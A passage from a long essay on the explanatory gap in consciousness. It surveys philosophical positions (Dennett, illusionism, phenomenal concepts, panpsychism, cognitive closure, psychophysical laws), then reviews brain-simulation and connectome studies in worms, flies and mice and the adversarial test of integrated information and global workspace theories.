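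Levine's argument also survives, in a changed form. Seeger finds two versions of it in Levine's writings. In the earlier version, which Block and Stalnaker threaten, a good explanation lets us deduce the higher-level fact by analysing the concepts involved. In the later version, an explanation may rest on an identity that scientists accept because it explains so much. Levine can therefore give up the claim that anyone could deduce the facts about water, and still say that the identity of pain with a brain process leaves us with more to ask, while the identity of water with H₂O does not.

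Chalmers and Jackson think that an identity nobody could deduce would work like a psychophysical law. We would infer it from correlations, add it to physics as an extra principle, and use it to predict who feels what. They write that the gap "might be bridged, but it would not be closed". Their best evidence that water differs from consciousness may be that any remaining uncertainty about water concerns words. When people discovered that jade was two minerals, they had to decide whether to call both jade, but neither choice left them ignorant of anything about the stones. Someone who wonders whether an injured crab is in pain, however, wants to know what the crab feels, not what to call its state.

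On Block and Stalnaker's view, physical detail can provide evidence for an identity, but it cannot let us deduce an experience. Such evidence led chemists to a single identity for water. Levine argued in 1983 that it could not do the same for pain, and none of the replies to his critics removes this difficulty.

Suppose we meet aliens who wince, complain and avoid injury as we do, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic. When we are hurt, our C-fibres fire; when they are hurt, valves open, which Levine calls D-valves. Pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens don't feel it, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, in which case they do. Physicists faced a similar question about whether radiation in empty space has a temperature. They could answer it because they knew what temperature does, and found that a body and the radiation around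 it exchange energy until their temperatures match. If we knew which properties of C-fibres made pain hurt, we could check whether D-valves had them too. Until we do, even a record of every particle in both nervous systems would fit both hypotheses equally well.

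## What could close the gap, according to each position

Neuroscientists could map the hydraulic aliens' nervous systems completely and still disagree about whether the aliens feel pain. What would settle the question depends on why the explanatory gap exists. Different philosophers attribute it to a mistake about what needs explaining, our concepts of experience, ignorance about matter, the limits of human minds, or a missing law of nature.

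### Was life ever this puzzling?

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) expects the gap to disappear as scientists explain more of what brains do. He imagines a vitalist, someone who thinks that living things contain more than physics and chemistry can explain. The vitalist agrees that molecular biologists will explain reproduction, growth and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems. He thinks the hard problem is life itself, because we can imagine something that does all these things and isn't alive. We would now say that he is wrong about what he can imagine, since being alive consists of doing such things. Dennett thinks Chalmers makes the same mistake about consciousness.

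To support this, Dennett lists what impresses him about his own mind, such as his delight in some things and dismay at others, his inability to keep more than a few items in mind, and the way a vivid memory of a death can move him to tears. He regards all of these as abilities and reactions, which a theory of the brain's functions could explain. He thinks that if we subtract them, nothing is left except some people's conviction that there must be something more. On this view, a complete explanation of a toothache only has to cover effects such as how it seizes our attention, ruins our concentration and makes us dread cold drinks.

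In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that Dennett had to imagine his vitalist because real vitalists wanted to know how a merely physical system could reproduce or adapt, and did not ask why these functions were accompanied by life.

History mostly supports Chalmers. In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He could not think of a machine that would still work after being cut in half, so he concluded that something nonphysical guides development. His puzzle was about what embryos do, and biologists solved it when they learned that each cell carries a full set of genes and that signals from neighbouring cells affect which genes it uses.

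But at least one vitalist resembled Dennett's. The English botanist Nehemiah Grew argued in 1701 that the parts of a watch are no more alive when properly assembled than when in a heap, so it seems no account of how parts work together would have satisfied him. However, he also regarded sensation and thought as higher forms of life, so some of what puzzled him may have been consciousness.

The comparison with vitalism is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that science will never explain something. But it does not show that consciousness is a matter of function, as life turned out to be, and Chalmers disputes that it is.

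Dennett also claims, independently of any historical argument, that nothing is left after we subtract the functions. Chalmers answers with an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If we took away a colour's hue, there might be nothing left to see, but colours also have brightness and saturation. In the same way, experience might be impossible without certain functions and still be more than those functions. Chalmers adds that most people think it is more, as did most respondents in informal surveys even at Tufts, Dennett's own university. Dennett has accepted that his view is counterintuitive, so he needs to explain why so many people are convinced that something is left over.

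### Explaining the conviction instead

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) treats this conviction as the main thing to explain. Suppose someone seems to bend spoons by thought alone. We could revise physics to allow for psychic forces, look for a known force that could explain it, such as magnetism, or try to find out how the trick works. Frankish recommends the last approach for consciousness. According to illusionism, our experiences have no felt qualities, but introspection misrepresents them as having some.

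A person with a toothache is in a complicated brain state that records where the damage is and how bad it is, draws attention and causes distress. Introspection misses most of this complexity and represents the whole state as one simple, indescribable feeling. Frankish calls the physical property that we mistake for a feeling "quasi-phenomenal", and he replaces the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining why we are so sure that we have such feelings.

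Physical detail would help with the illusion problem, especially detail about how the brain monitors its own states. Judging that one has ineffable feelings leads to speech and other behaviour, and many opponents of physicalism agree that science can explain behaviour without mentioning anything nonphysical. Frankish uses this concession to argue that if we can explain people's beliefs about felt qualities without assuming that such qualities exist, those beliefs are no longer evidence for them. He compares this to belief in UFOs, which would no longer be evidence for UFOs if we could fully explain it without assuming that there are any.

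Many people feel that illusionism can't be right, because the illusion of being in pain would hurt. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) puts it, having the impression of being in pain is already having an experience, so illusionism seems to presuppose what it denies.

Frankish answers that the objection holds only if "seeming to be in pain" means having an experience that feels like pain. He means that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a painful quality, and this representation can be false. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares the illusion to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. Richard Gregory built an object that looks like this triangle from one angle, although there is no impossible triangle in the object or in the viewer's head.

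This makes illusionism consistent, but the comparison with Gregory's object is of limited help because the viewer still has a visual experience of a triangle. Illusionists must explain how a representation without any felt quality could be as vivid as a toothache. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) notes that they must also explain why some neural structures produce the illusion and others do not. Nobody has a detailed answer yet, though experiments could address these questions.

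In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish accuses critics who assume we have felt qualities of begging the question, since that is what the dispute is about. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that physicalists have to be illusionists, but thinks this is a reason to reject physicalism. He argues that if our judgments about consciousness have no rational basis, neither does our physical picture of the world. An illusionist can reply that physics depends on people reading their instruments correctly, which they could do even if they were wrong about the nature of their experiences, though it is much harder to convince someone with a toothache that the pain itself is open to doubt.

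### Thoughts that contain what they are about

Some physicalists accept that felt qualities are real and identify them with brain states. They agree that nobody could deduce these qualities from a description of the brain, but attribute this to the concepts we use when we think about our own experiences. Philosophers call this the phenomenal concept strategy. If it worked, we would have a physical explanation of why we can't deduce the feeling of a toothache from physics.

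Brian Loar proposed an influential version in 1990. A hiker may learn to recognise a certain cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. If she later read a description of its cells, she could not tell from her concept alone that it was the same plant. But her concept picks out the cactus by how it looks to her, which is distinct from the cactus itself. Loar thought our concepts of experience lack this intermediate step, because we pick out a pain simply by its hurting.

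The philosopher David Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. When we think about a pain, we think "that state: ___", and the pain itself, or a faint imagined copy, fills the blank. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog, 2012) develops a similar account. When someone thinks about the toothache she is having, the toothache is physically part of her thought, whereas a thought about water doesn't have to contain water. Because this way of thinking about pain doesn't describe what pain does, we can't deduce the pain from any amount of information about what the brain does.

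In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau argues that it is easy to commit what he calls the antipathetic fallacy. When we consider the claim that pain is the firing of certain neurons, the word "pain" may bring a slight twinge to mind, but "the firing of certain neurons" does not. We conclude that the second phrase leaves out the feeling. He considers this a mistake because a phrase can refer to a pain without causing one.

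The fallacy would help explain the lingering belief in dualism that Papineau blames for the gap. He finds evidence of this belief in how even physicalists say that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it. Fire gives rise to smoke, but sodium chloride does not give rise to salt, because it *is* salt. In Papineau's view, the feeling of a gap would disappear if we could fully accept that pain is a brain process.

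### Chalmers's dilemma

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) sets out a "master argument" against every version of the phenomenal concept strategy. Each version explains the gap by some special feature of our concepts, such as containing the experiences they refer to. He asks whether we can conceive of zombies whose concepts lack that feature.

1. If we can, the physical facts do not explain why our concepts have it. The strategy has then replaced a gap between brains and experiences with a gap between brains and concepts.
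2. If we cannot, zombies have the feature too. But they do not seem to know what we know. When Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she learns what it is like to see red. Her zombie twin learns to sort red things and can think "I am in this state now", but there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she has nothing of that kind to learn. A feature that both of them have cannot explain what only Mary learns.

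Either way, the feature does not explain the gap in physical terms. The argument requires only that zombies are conceivable, which most defenders of the strategy accept.

Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, deny that zombies know less than we do. They suggest that when a zombie calls itself conscious, it is talking about whatever state it has in place of an experience, which they call a "schmenomenal" state. The zombie has such states, so its claim is true. Chalmers anticipates this kind of reply by imagining two zombies who argue about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond function. Most of us would side with the zombie who says no. Carruthers and Veillet can consistently side with the other, but it is odd to think that a being with no experiences would be right to insist that it is conscious in that sense. Murillo-Lara objects that zombies are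 the wrong test because they lack a kind of mental state that we have, and this alone might explain why they do not share our knowledge.

Balog accepts what Chalmers says about each half of the dilemma but denies that it refutes physicalism. If we describe the special feature in terms of experience, as something in the thought that hurts, the description explains what we know about pain, but the physical facts don't explain why the thought has that feature. If we describe the feature physically, as a certain pattern of firing neurons, physics explains it, but the description doesn't explain what we know about pain. Balog thinks both descriptions are of the same fact, and that an explanation can make sense to us under one description and not under another. If she is right, the master argument reveals a second gap in our understanding, with the same cause as the first, but gives no evidence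 of a gap in nature.

Balog's reply keeps physicalism consistent. She claims little more, since she thinks neither side can refute the other by reasoning alone. But she gives up the most attractive part of the strategy, its promise to explain the gap in purely physical terms. Even if a perfect model of the brain included the firing pattern inside the thought, we could still ask why the pattern's presence there gives anyone knowledge of pain. More detail would help establish which brain state is identical to pain, but it would not let anyone deduce the pain.

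Levine's aliens remain a difficulty, because it is unclear whether the identity covers their D-valves too. Papineau doubts that such questions are good ones. He asks whether scientists who wonder which states of a fish are conscious are looking for a real division in nature. Events appear on the television news because cameras happened to be there, not because they are different in kind from other events. Similarly, he suspects that our conscious states differ from other physical states only because we have access to them for reasoning and action. If he is right, once we know what information the aliens can use and how, there is nothing more to find out. This view is consistent but hard to believe about suffering, since it seems that an injured animal must either hurt or not.

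### The inner nature of matter

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes how matter behaves but not what matter is in itself. Russellian monists think that matter's inner nature is the source of consciousness. On this view, zombies are conceivable because we can imagine something else playing the same roles in the brain without any feeling.

If Russellian monists are right, more detailed physical models will not close the gap, because they only describe more of how matter behaves. We would need a theory of matter's inner nature. On this view, pain also need not be a by-product of the brain with no effects of its own, since it would be part of what produces the effects that neuroscientists describe from the outside.

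Many Russellian monists are also panpsychists, who hold that experience in some simple form exists throughout nature. Galen Strawson argues that liquidity can arise from molecules that are not liquid because both are a matter of how things move and hold together. He thinks nothing comparable could produce experience from matter that has none, so at least some of the basic ingredients must already have it. Philip Goff argues from introspection, which he takes to be our only direct view of matter's inner nature. Since introspection reveals consciousness in our brains, he thinks the simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter is similar. But this generalizes from human brains alone, which are unusual in other ways.

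Panpsychists face the combination problem. They must explain how the tiny experiences of all the particles in a brain could add up to one toothache. William James illustrated the difficulty in 1890. If twelve men each think as hard as they can of one word from a twelve-word sentence, nobody will be aware of the whole sentence, however close together the men stand. Papineau points out that a toothache would be quite different from anything a particle feels, so the step from small experiences to large ones seems as mysterious as the step from matter to mind. He adds that if introspection reveals the nature of pain, it should reveal that pain has parts, but pain seems simple.

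Goff has suggested that experiences may combine through a special bond that we never notice from the outside, because physics describes only behaviour. He has also defended the view that the universe as a whole is the basic conscious thing, which raises the opposite problem of how one mind could contain many separate ones. Other Russellian monists think the inner nature of matter is something from which experience follows, rather than experience itself. They therefore don't have to explain how tiny minds combine, but nobody can say what this inner nature is.

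It is also unclear whether Russellian monism gives pain a causal role. Papineau objects that if a conscious and an unconscious inner nature could produce the same behaviour, it makes no difference to behaviour which one we have. A Russellian monist can reply that the inner nature we have still causes our behaviour, even though another could have taken its place. This reply seems right, but it does not explain why pain in particular should make us pull away, because on this view something without feeling could have had the same effect.

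### Facts that nobody has discovered

In *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), Daniel Stoljar offers the more modest hypothesis that we may be ignorant of some facts that do not involve experience but that, together with the facts we know, entail it. In that case, we can conceive of zombies only because we don't know enough to see that they are impossible.

Stoljar illustrates this with slugs that live on a mosaic made only of triangular tiles and pie-slice tiles. Some of the slices fit together into circles. The slugs have one sense that detects triangles and another that detects circles, but neither detects individual slices. A philosophical slug would notice that no arrangement of triangles makes a circle, and might wrongly conclude that circles are a basic feature of the world because it does not know about the slices.

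Broad also lacked the facts needed to explain chemical bonds, but the argument from structure and dynamics suggests that consciousness is different. Quantum mechanics could explain chemical bonds because both concern how particles are arranged and how they move. If every future discovery in physics is also about structure and dynamics, new facts will not help. Stoljar can reply that we cannot say what undiscovered facts must be like. That is fair, but it also means that his hypothesis leaves scientists with no idea what to look for. Measuring more neurons or ion channels of the known kinds would not help unless the measurements happened to reveal something new.

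### A solution we could never understand

Balog raises the possibility that understanding consciousness is beyond us. Colin McGinn argued for this in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He believes that some natural property of the brain fully explains consciousness, but he thinks humans are cognitively closed to that property, which means that our minds cannot form the concept of it, much as a monkey cannot form the concept of an electron.

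McGinn argues that we cannot discover P, the property of the brain that would explain consciousness, by introspection, perception or inference. We know what pain is like through introspection, but we don't learn how it depends on the brain. When we study the brain with our senses and instruments, we find only objects and processes in space. McGinn also argues that we cannot infer P from these observations the way physicists inferred the existence of atoms, because we introduce new concepts to explain what we observe, and explaining observations of the brain only ever requires more physical concepts.

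Cognitive closure is different from undecidability. No fixed method of calculation works for the undecidable grids, however intelligent the person using it. If McGinn is right, P is hidden only from minds like ours, and Laplace's calculator could deduce consciousness from P if someone gave it the right concepts. McGinn thinks the explanatory gap is conceptual, in the sense used earlier, but that we will never close it. More physical detail would not help us, and a different kind of mind might not need it.

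Dennett objected that the monkey is a poor comparison, because a monkey is not even puzzled by electrons. We understand the question about consciousness, and he saw no reason to think a creature could understand a question but not be able to understand any answer. McGinn's defenders can reply that asking is often much easier than answering. People wondered what stars were thousands of years before anyone had the concept of nuclear fusion. But people did eventually acquire that concept, so the example also weakens McGinn's case.

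McGinn's argument about inference has a similar weakness. Scientists who study consciousness already combine what people say about their experiences with recordings of their brains, so they do not have to form concepts from observations of the brain alone. Physicists have also used mathematics to form concepts very unlike anything we perceive, such as that of a quantum state. McGinn may still be right that we will never find P, but his argument does not establish it.

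### What it would take to discover a psychophysical law

*Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) describes two options for non-physicalists such as Chalmers. They can give a richer account of the physical, as Russellian monists do, or treat experience as a further basic ingredient of the world. Chalmers's psychophysical laws belong to the second option.

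Psychologists already have simple laws that connect the physical world with how things seem. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that the strength S of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the intensity I of its cause:

S = k log(I/I₀)

Here I₀ is the weakest intensity a person can detect, and k is a constant that depends on the sense. According to this law, a light seems to grow brighter by the same amount each time its intensity doubles. Later experiments showed that the law is only approximate. It also presupposes that the person sees something. A basic psychophysical law would have to specify which physical systems have experiences and what those experiences are like.

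To find a law linking brain activity to experience, researchers would record people's brain activity, ask them what they experience and look for the simplest law that fits all the results. They would then accept this law without a deeper explanation. Detailed measurements would be essential because they would rule out many candidates. But experimenters can test a law only on people who can tell them what they feel. Two laws might make the same predictions for everyone who has ever reported pain but different predictions for crabs, and researchers could then choose between them only on grounds such as simplicity.

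Integrated information theory tries to match experiences to physical systems in general. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) explains that the theory begins with the structure of experience and translates it into a structure of causes and effects, which researchers can look for in the brain. The paper argues that a match built up from physics would always feel like a "brute identity", however thorough it was, and that starting from experience makes the match easier to understand. This may make the pairing of a particular structure with a particular experience less arbitrary. But someone who knew only the physical facts could calculate the causal structure and would still need the theory to conclude that anything was felt. The theory therefore works like a psychophysical law when the question is whether consciousness can be derived from physical facts.

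Dennett thinks there is nothing for such laws to explain. He says physicists had independent evidence for treating mass and charge as basic properties, but the only evidence for treating experience as basic is our belief that we have it. He compares this to "cutism", the proposal that cuteness is a basic property of nature because some things are just obviously cute. Chalmers replies that experience is itself one of the things a theory must explain, so he is not introducing it to explain something else. He adds that our evidence for space and time comes from observing things in space and time. Cuteness is different, because we can account for it by describing cute things and our reactions to them.

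This is a good reply if we know from our own case that we have experiences that go beyond function. Dennett and Frankish deny that, so the argument about laws depends on whether a toothache is more than what it does.

### How philosophers divide

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 academic philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited, answered questions on these topics. Of those who answered the question about the mind, 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32 per cent non-physicalism. On consciousness, according to the summary in SelfAwarePatterns' *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 33 per cent favoured functionalism, which explains mental states by what they do. Dualism was favoured by 22 per cent and the identity of experiences with brain states by 13 per cent. Less than 8 per cent favoured panpsychism, and less than 5 per cent favoured eliminativism, the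 option closest to illusionism.

About 62 per cent thought there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 30 per cent thought there isn't. Since far fewer than 62 per cent rejected physicalism, many physicalists seem to accept that the problem is real. The answers about zombies also suggest this. The largest group, 37 per cent, thought zombies are conceivable but not possible, as defenders of identity without derivation believe. Another 24 per cent thought zombies are possible, and 16 per cent thought they are not even conceivable.

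Conscience and Consciousness' *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) notes that the 2009 survey did not include panpsychism as an option, and that only 2 per cent of philosophers in the 2020 survey said that particles are conscious, far fewer than favoured panpsychism. Some philosophers may have been thinking of brain research when they answered one question and of the hard problem when they answered the other. The 2020 survey did not offer Stoljar's or McGinn's view.

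| Position | Cause of the gap | Would more physical detail help? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's functional view | We think there is something to explain beyond what the brain does | Yes, by explaining the remaining functions |
| Illusionism | Introspection misrepresents brain states as having felt qualities | Yes, especially detail about introspection |
| Identity without derivation | We have special concepts of experience, or never fully believe the identity | It helps to find the identity, but not to deduce the experience |
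| Russellian monism | Physics does not describe the inner nature of matter | No |
| Ignorance hypothesis | We do not know some of the relevant facts | Only if it reveals facts of a new kind |
| Cognitive closure | Human minds cannot form the concept they need | No |
| Basic psychophysical laws | Experience depends on laws that are not part of physics | It helps to find the laws, but cannot replace them |

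## What detailed models of brains have explained so far

Neuroscientists have now built enough detailed models of brains to show what added detail achieves. A model might predict what an animal does, predict what a person reports about her experience, or explain why there is any experience at all. Researchers have made the most progress on predicting behaviour, and the animal they have been modelling the longest is C. elegans, a worm one millimetre long.

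### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of how these neurons connect, called a connectome, after some fifteen years of tracing cells by hand through electron microscope images. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, through which current passes directly between cells. Biologists used the map to identify the neurons that make a worm back away from a touch, and confirmed their choice by killing those cells with a laser.

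The map was much less useful for predicting how signals spread through the whole network. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used 113 worms altered so that light could activate a single neuron while a fluorescent protein showed the activity of the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310. They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, following signals along every path.

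Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest, but overall agreement was poor. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the simulation scored below zero, which is worse than guessing that every pair responds equally. Agreement remained poor even when the team adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excites or inhibits, to fit the measurements.

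Some of the missing information is about neuropeptides, which the wiring does not show. Neurons release these small molecules into the surrounding fluid, where they can drift to and act on cells the neurons have no synapse with. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the connectome predicted the responses somewhat better. Neuropeptides can also reverse the expected effect of a synapse. For example, the neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide.

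Other teams have built models with more biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the main attempts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls but whose body sends no signals back to its neurons. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds this feedback. It has 136 neurons, each made of many small compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, in a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity resembled those in recordings, so the match with those recordings is partly built in. The zigzagging is better evidence for the model, but it is only one behaviour.

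A model can also predict a worm's movements with very little biological detail. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes one that works out the worm's changing shape from recordings of its neurons, including recordings it was not trained on. To make the problem manageable, the researchers assumed that each neuron's activity depends only on how the worm is moving, so this step ignores the connections between neurons. In the worm, good predictions are therefore possible without the wiring, which gives poor predictions on its own.

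### A fly's brain in a computer

The fruit fly's brain is far larger, yet a simple model of it works surprisingly well. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in one female fly's brain. Software traced the cells through electron microscope images, and scientists and volunteers around the world corrected its mistakes.

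In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. The simulation has fewer neurons than the map, probably because they used an earlier version of it. Most of the cells missing from that version were light receptors in the eyes, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

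Every neuron in the simulation follows the same simple rules. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls when signals arrive, and drifts back when they stop. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The researchers put in the connections between neurons and a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, which determines whether it excites or inhibits others. They took the other numbers from earlier work, except the strength of a single synapse, which they chose themselves. At that strength, about 160 excitatory synapses must signal at once to make a resting neuron fire.

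When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the signal spread to a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This alone is weak evidence, because they had chosen the synapse strength to produce this result. But when they shuffled the strengths of the connections, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result also depends on the fly's actual wiring.

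Predictions about live flies are a stronger test. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to food. In the simulation these neurons inhibited feeding, and when the team activated them with light in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often. Certain touch-sensitive neurons make a fly clean its antennae. One group of them, JO-F, has 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers cleaning, yet it barely activated that neuron in the simulation. Recordings from real flies showed the same weak response. The simulation suggests this is because JO-F also excites three other neurons that seem to inhibit the same target, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in flies.

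Of the predictions that the team could check in experiments, 91 per cent were correct. However, 106 of the 164 were about which types of neuron make a fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 of these types do, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, compared with the simulation's 101. Without these predictions the success rate is 84 per cent, which is probably the fairer number.

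Many of the mistakes have clear causes. All the simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so a neuron that works by quieting an active neighbour has no effect. The simulation also leaves out neuropeptides, and it failed to predict the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on them.

The most complete test so far is *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026), which used a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The team kept the settings of the earlier simulation, connected 172,433 neurons to a simulated body and let it walk through nine arenas with walls and sources of odour. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the team gave each neuron the same number of connections but with different partners, it reached 18 per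 cent. When they switched off the senses and replayed the original leg commands from a slightly rotated start, it reached 2 per cent.

The first number is easy to overinterpret because the researchers wrote the steering rule themselves. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right, and the simulated brain determines only how strongly the fly turns towards or away from the smell. The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven behaved as they do in the animal. The escape pathway failed at its last step because the map does not record gap junctions, and it worked once the team added the missing link by hand. In the simulation, every odour activated about 68 per cent of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, until the team reduced one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength.

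These are good explanations of behaviour. If the account of JO-F holds up, it explains why those neurons fail to start the cleaning as completely as physics explains why a gas presses on its container. But neither study made any predictions about what sugar tastes like to a fly, or whether it tastes of anything.

### Larger models and fewer checks

For mammals, researchers have had to choose between detail and size. The best-known attempt at detail is the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram began in Switzerland in 2005. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a reconstruction of a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They gave the neurons the branching shapes and electrical behaviour of recorded cells. Because nobody had mapped the connections in that piece of tissue, they used statistical rules to place synapses where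 branches came close together. When they changed the calcium level, the simulated tissue switched abruptly between synchronised waves and irregular firing. It also matched a number of recordings from brain slices and living animals that they had not used to tune it. The model had no eyes, whiskers or body, so they could not test it against a rat's behaviour.

Other groups aimed for larger simulations. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several, including an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, on the scale of a cat's visual cortex, and a network of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer that took 41 minutes to simulate one second. In 2009, Markram publicly attacked IBM's announcement, largely because the simulated neurons were simple points without branches.

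A simulation from November 2025 combined the two aims to a degree that was impossible ten years earlier. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and its partners simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. GeekWire reports that the data came from the Allen Institute's catalogues of mouse cell types and connections between regions. The simulation tracks ions and voltages in many compartments of each cell, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called it a "technical milestone". That seems right, since the achievement is running a model of this size at all, and the simulation has not yet predicted any mouse behaviour.

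In September 2026, *CerebroSim* presented a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, roughly the number in a human brain. The connectomes of the worm and the fly record which neuron connects to which, but nobody has such a wiring diagram for a human brain, so researchers have to estimate its connections from averages and rules.

Models also become harder to check as brains get larger. Zanichelli and colleagues report that microscopes can now follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, but that no method has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. Researchers also very rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. Many different settings of a large model can therefore fit the same recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful model needs, and think the quickest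 way to find out is to model small animals accurately first.

### How researchers find the neural correlates of experience

A mouse cannot describe what it sees, so most research on experience itself relies on people. This research usually aims to find neural correlates of consciousness. The neural correlate of an experience is the smallest set of brain events that is enough for a person to have that experience in normal conditions.

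The standard method is to keep the stimulus the same while the experience changes. If one eye sees a face and the other a house, people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a mixture. Since the light entering the eyes is constant, brain activity that changes along with people's reports is a candidate for the correlate of the experience. In the 1990s Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to signal with levers which of two such pictures they saw. About a fifth of the neurons they recorded in early visual areas changed with what the monkey signalled, compared with around nine tenths in the areas that recognise objects.

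The weakness of this method is that an experience usually leads to other things, such as a decision, a memory and a report, and each of these has its own correlates. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues worked out what people were seeing from their eye movements and pupils, so nobody had to press a button to report it. Much of the activity in the front of the brain, which earlier studies had linked to changes in experience, disappeared.

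Researchers can also use what they know about correlates to produce experiences. Each point in the primary visual cortex corresponds to a place in the field of view, and applying a small current to that point makes people report a spot of light in the corresponding place. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp and colleagues used electrodes to trace the shapes of letters across this map, and blind volunteers could recognise the letters. The map predicts people's reports well, but it does not explain why the current produces an experience of light, or any experience at all.

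### Two theories of where consciousness comes from

Correlates alone do not show which feature of the brain activity matters. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence its own states as a whole. Φ (phi) measures how much of this power the network would lose if it were divided where the division does the least damage. A chain of neurons that passes signals in only one direction has a Φ of zero, because its later parts have no influence on its earlier ones. In the theory, only the network with the highest Φ among overlapping networks is conscious, and its pattern of internal causes and effects determines what the experience is like. The cerebellum holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people can lose much of it and remain conscious. The theory's proposed explanation is that the cerebellum's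 circuits work side by side and hardly affect each other. Tononi and his colleagues expect the highest Φ in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like networks.

According to global workspace theory, information is conscious if and only if the brain broadcasts it to all of its specialised processes. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later developed a neural version. The specialised processes recognise faces, plan movements and so on, mostly without our awareness. When one piece of information wins the competition for attention, neurons with long fibres amplify it and broadcast it to all the other processes, so that the person can remember it, talk about it and act on it. The broadcast starts suddenly, in what the theorists call ignition, about a third of a second after a picture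 appears. They expect the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to play a central part.

Integrated information theory has inspired a useful clinical test. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the brain's electrical response is. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues found that a single threshold correctly distinguished conscious from unconscious states in all 150 people whose reports showed whether they had been conscious, including some who woke from ketamine anaesthesia and described dreams. Doctors can then apply the test to patients who cannot respond. Its success does not confirm the theory, because workspace theorists would also expect a more complex response from a conscious brain.

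### Testing the theories against each other

Supporters of both theories had collected favourable evidence for years, mostly in their own experiments. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an attempt to change this. Leading supporters of each theory agreed in advance on the experiment, each theory's predictions and which results would count as failures. Researchers who favoured neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

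The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for two targets, such as one face and one object. About half of the pictures belonged to the other categories, so they were clearly visible but irrelevant to the task. The team scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which measures blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

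| | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the brain carries information about a picture** | At the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
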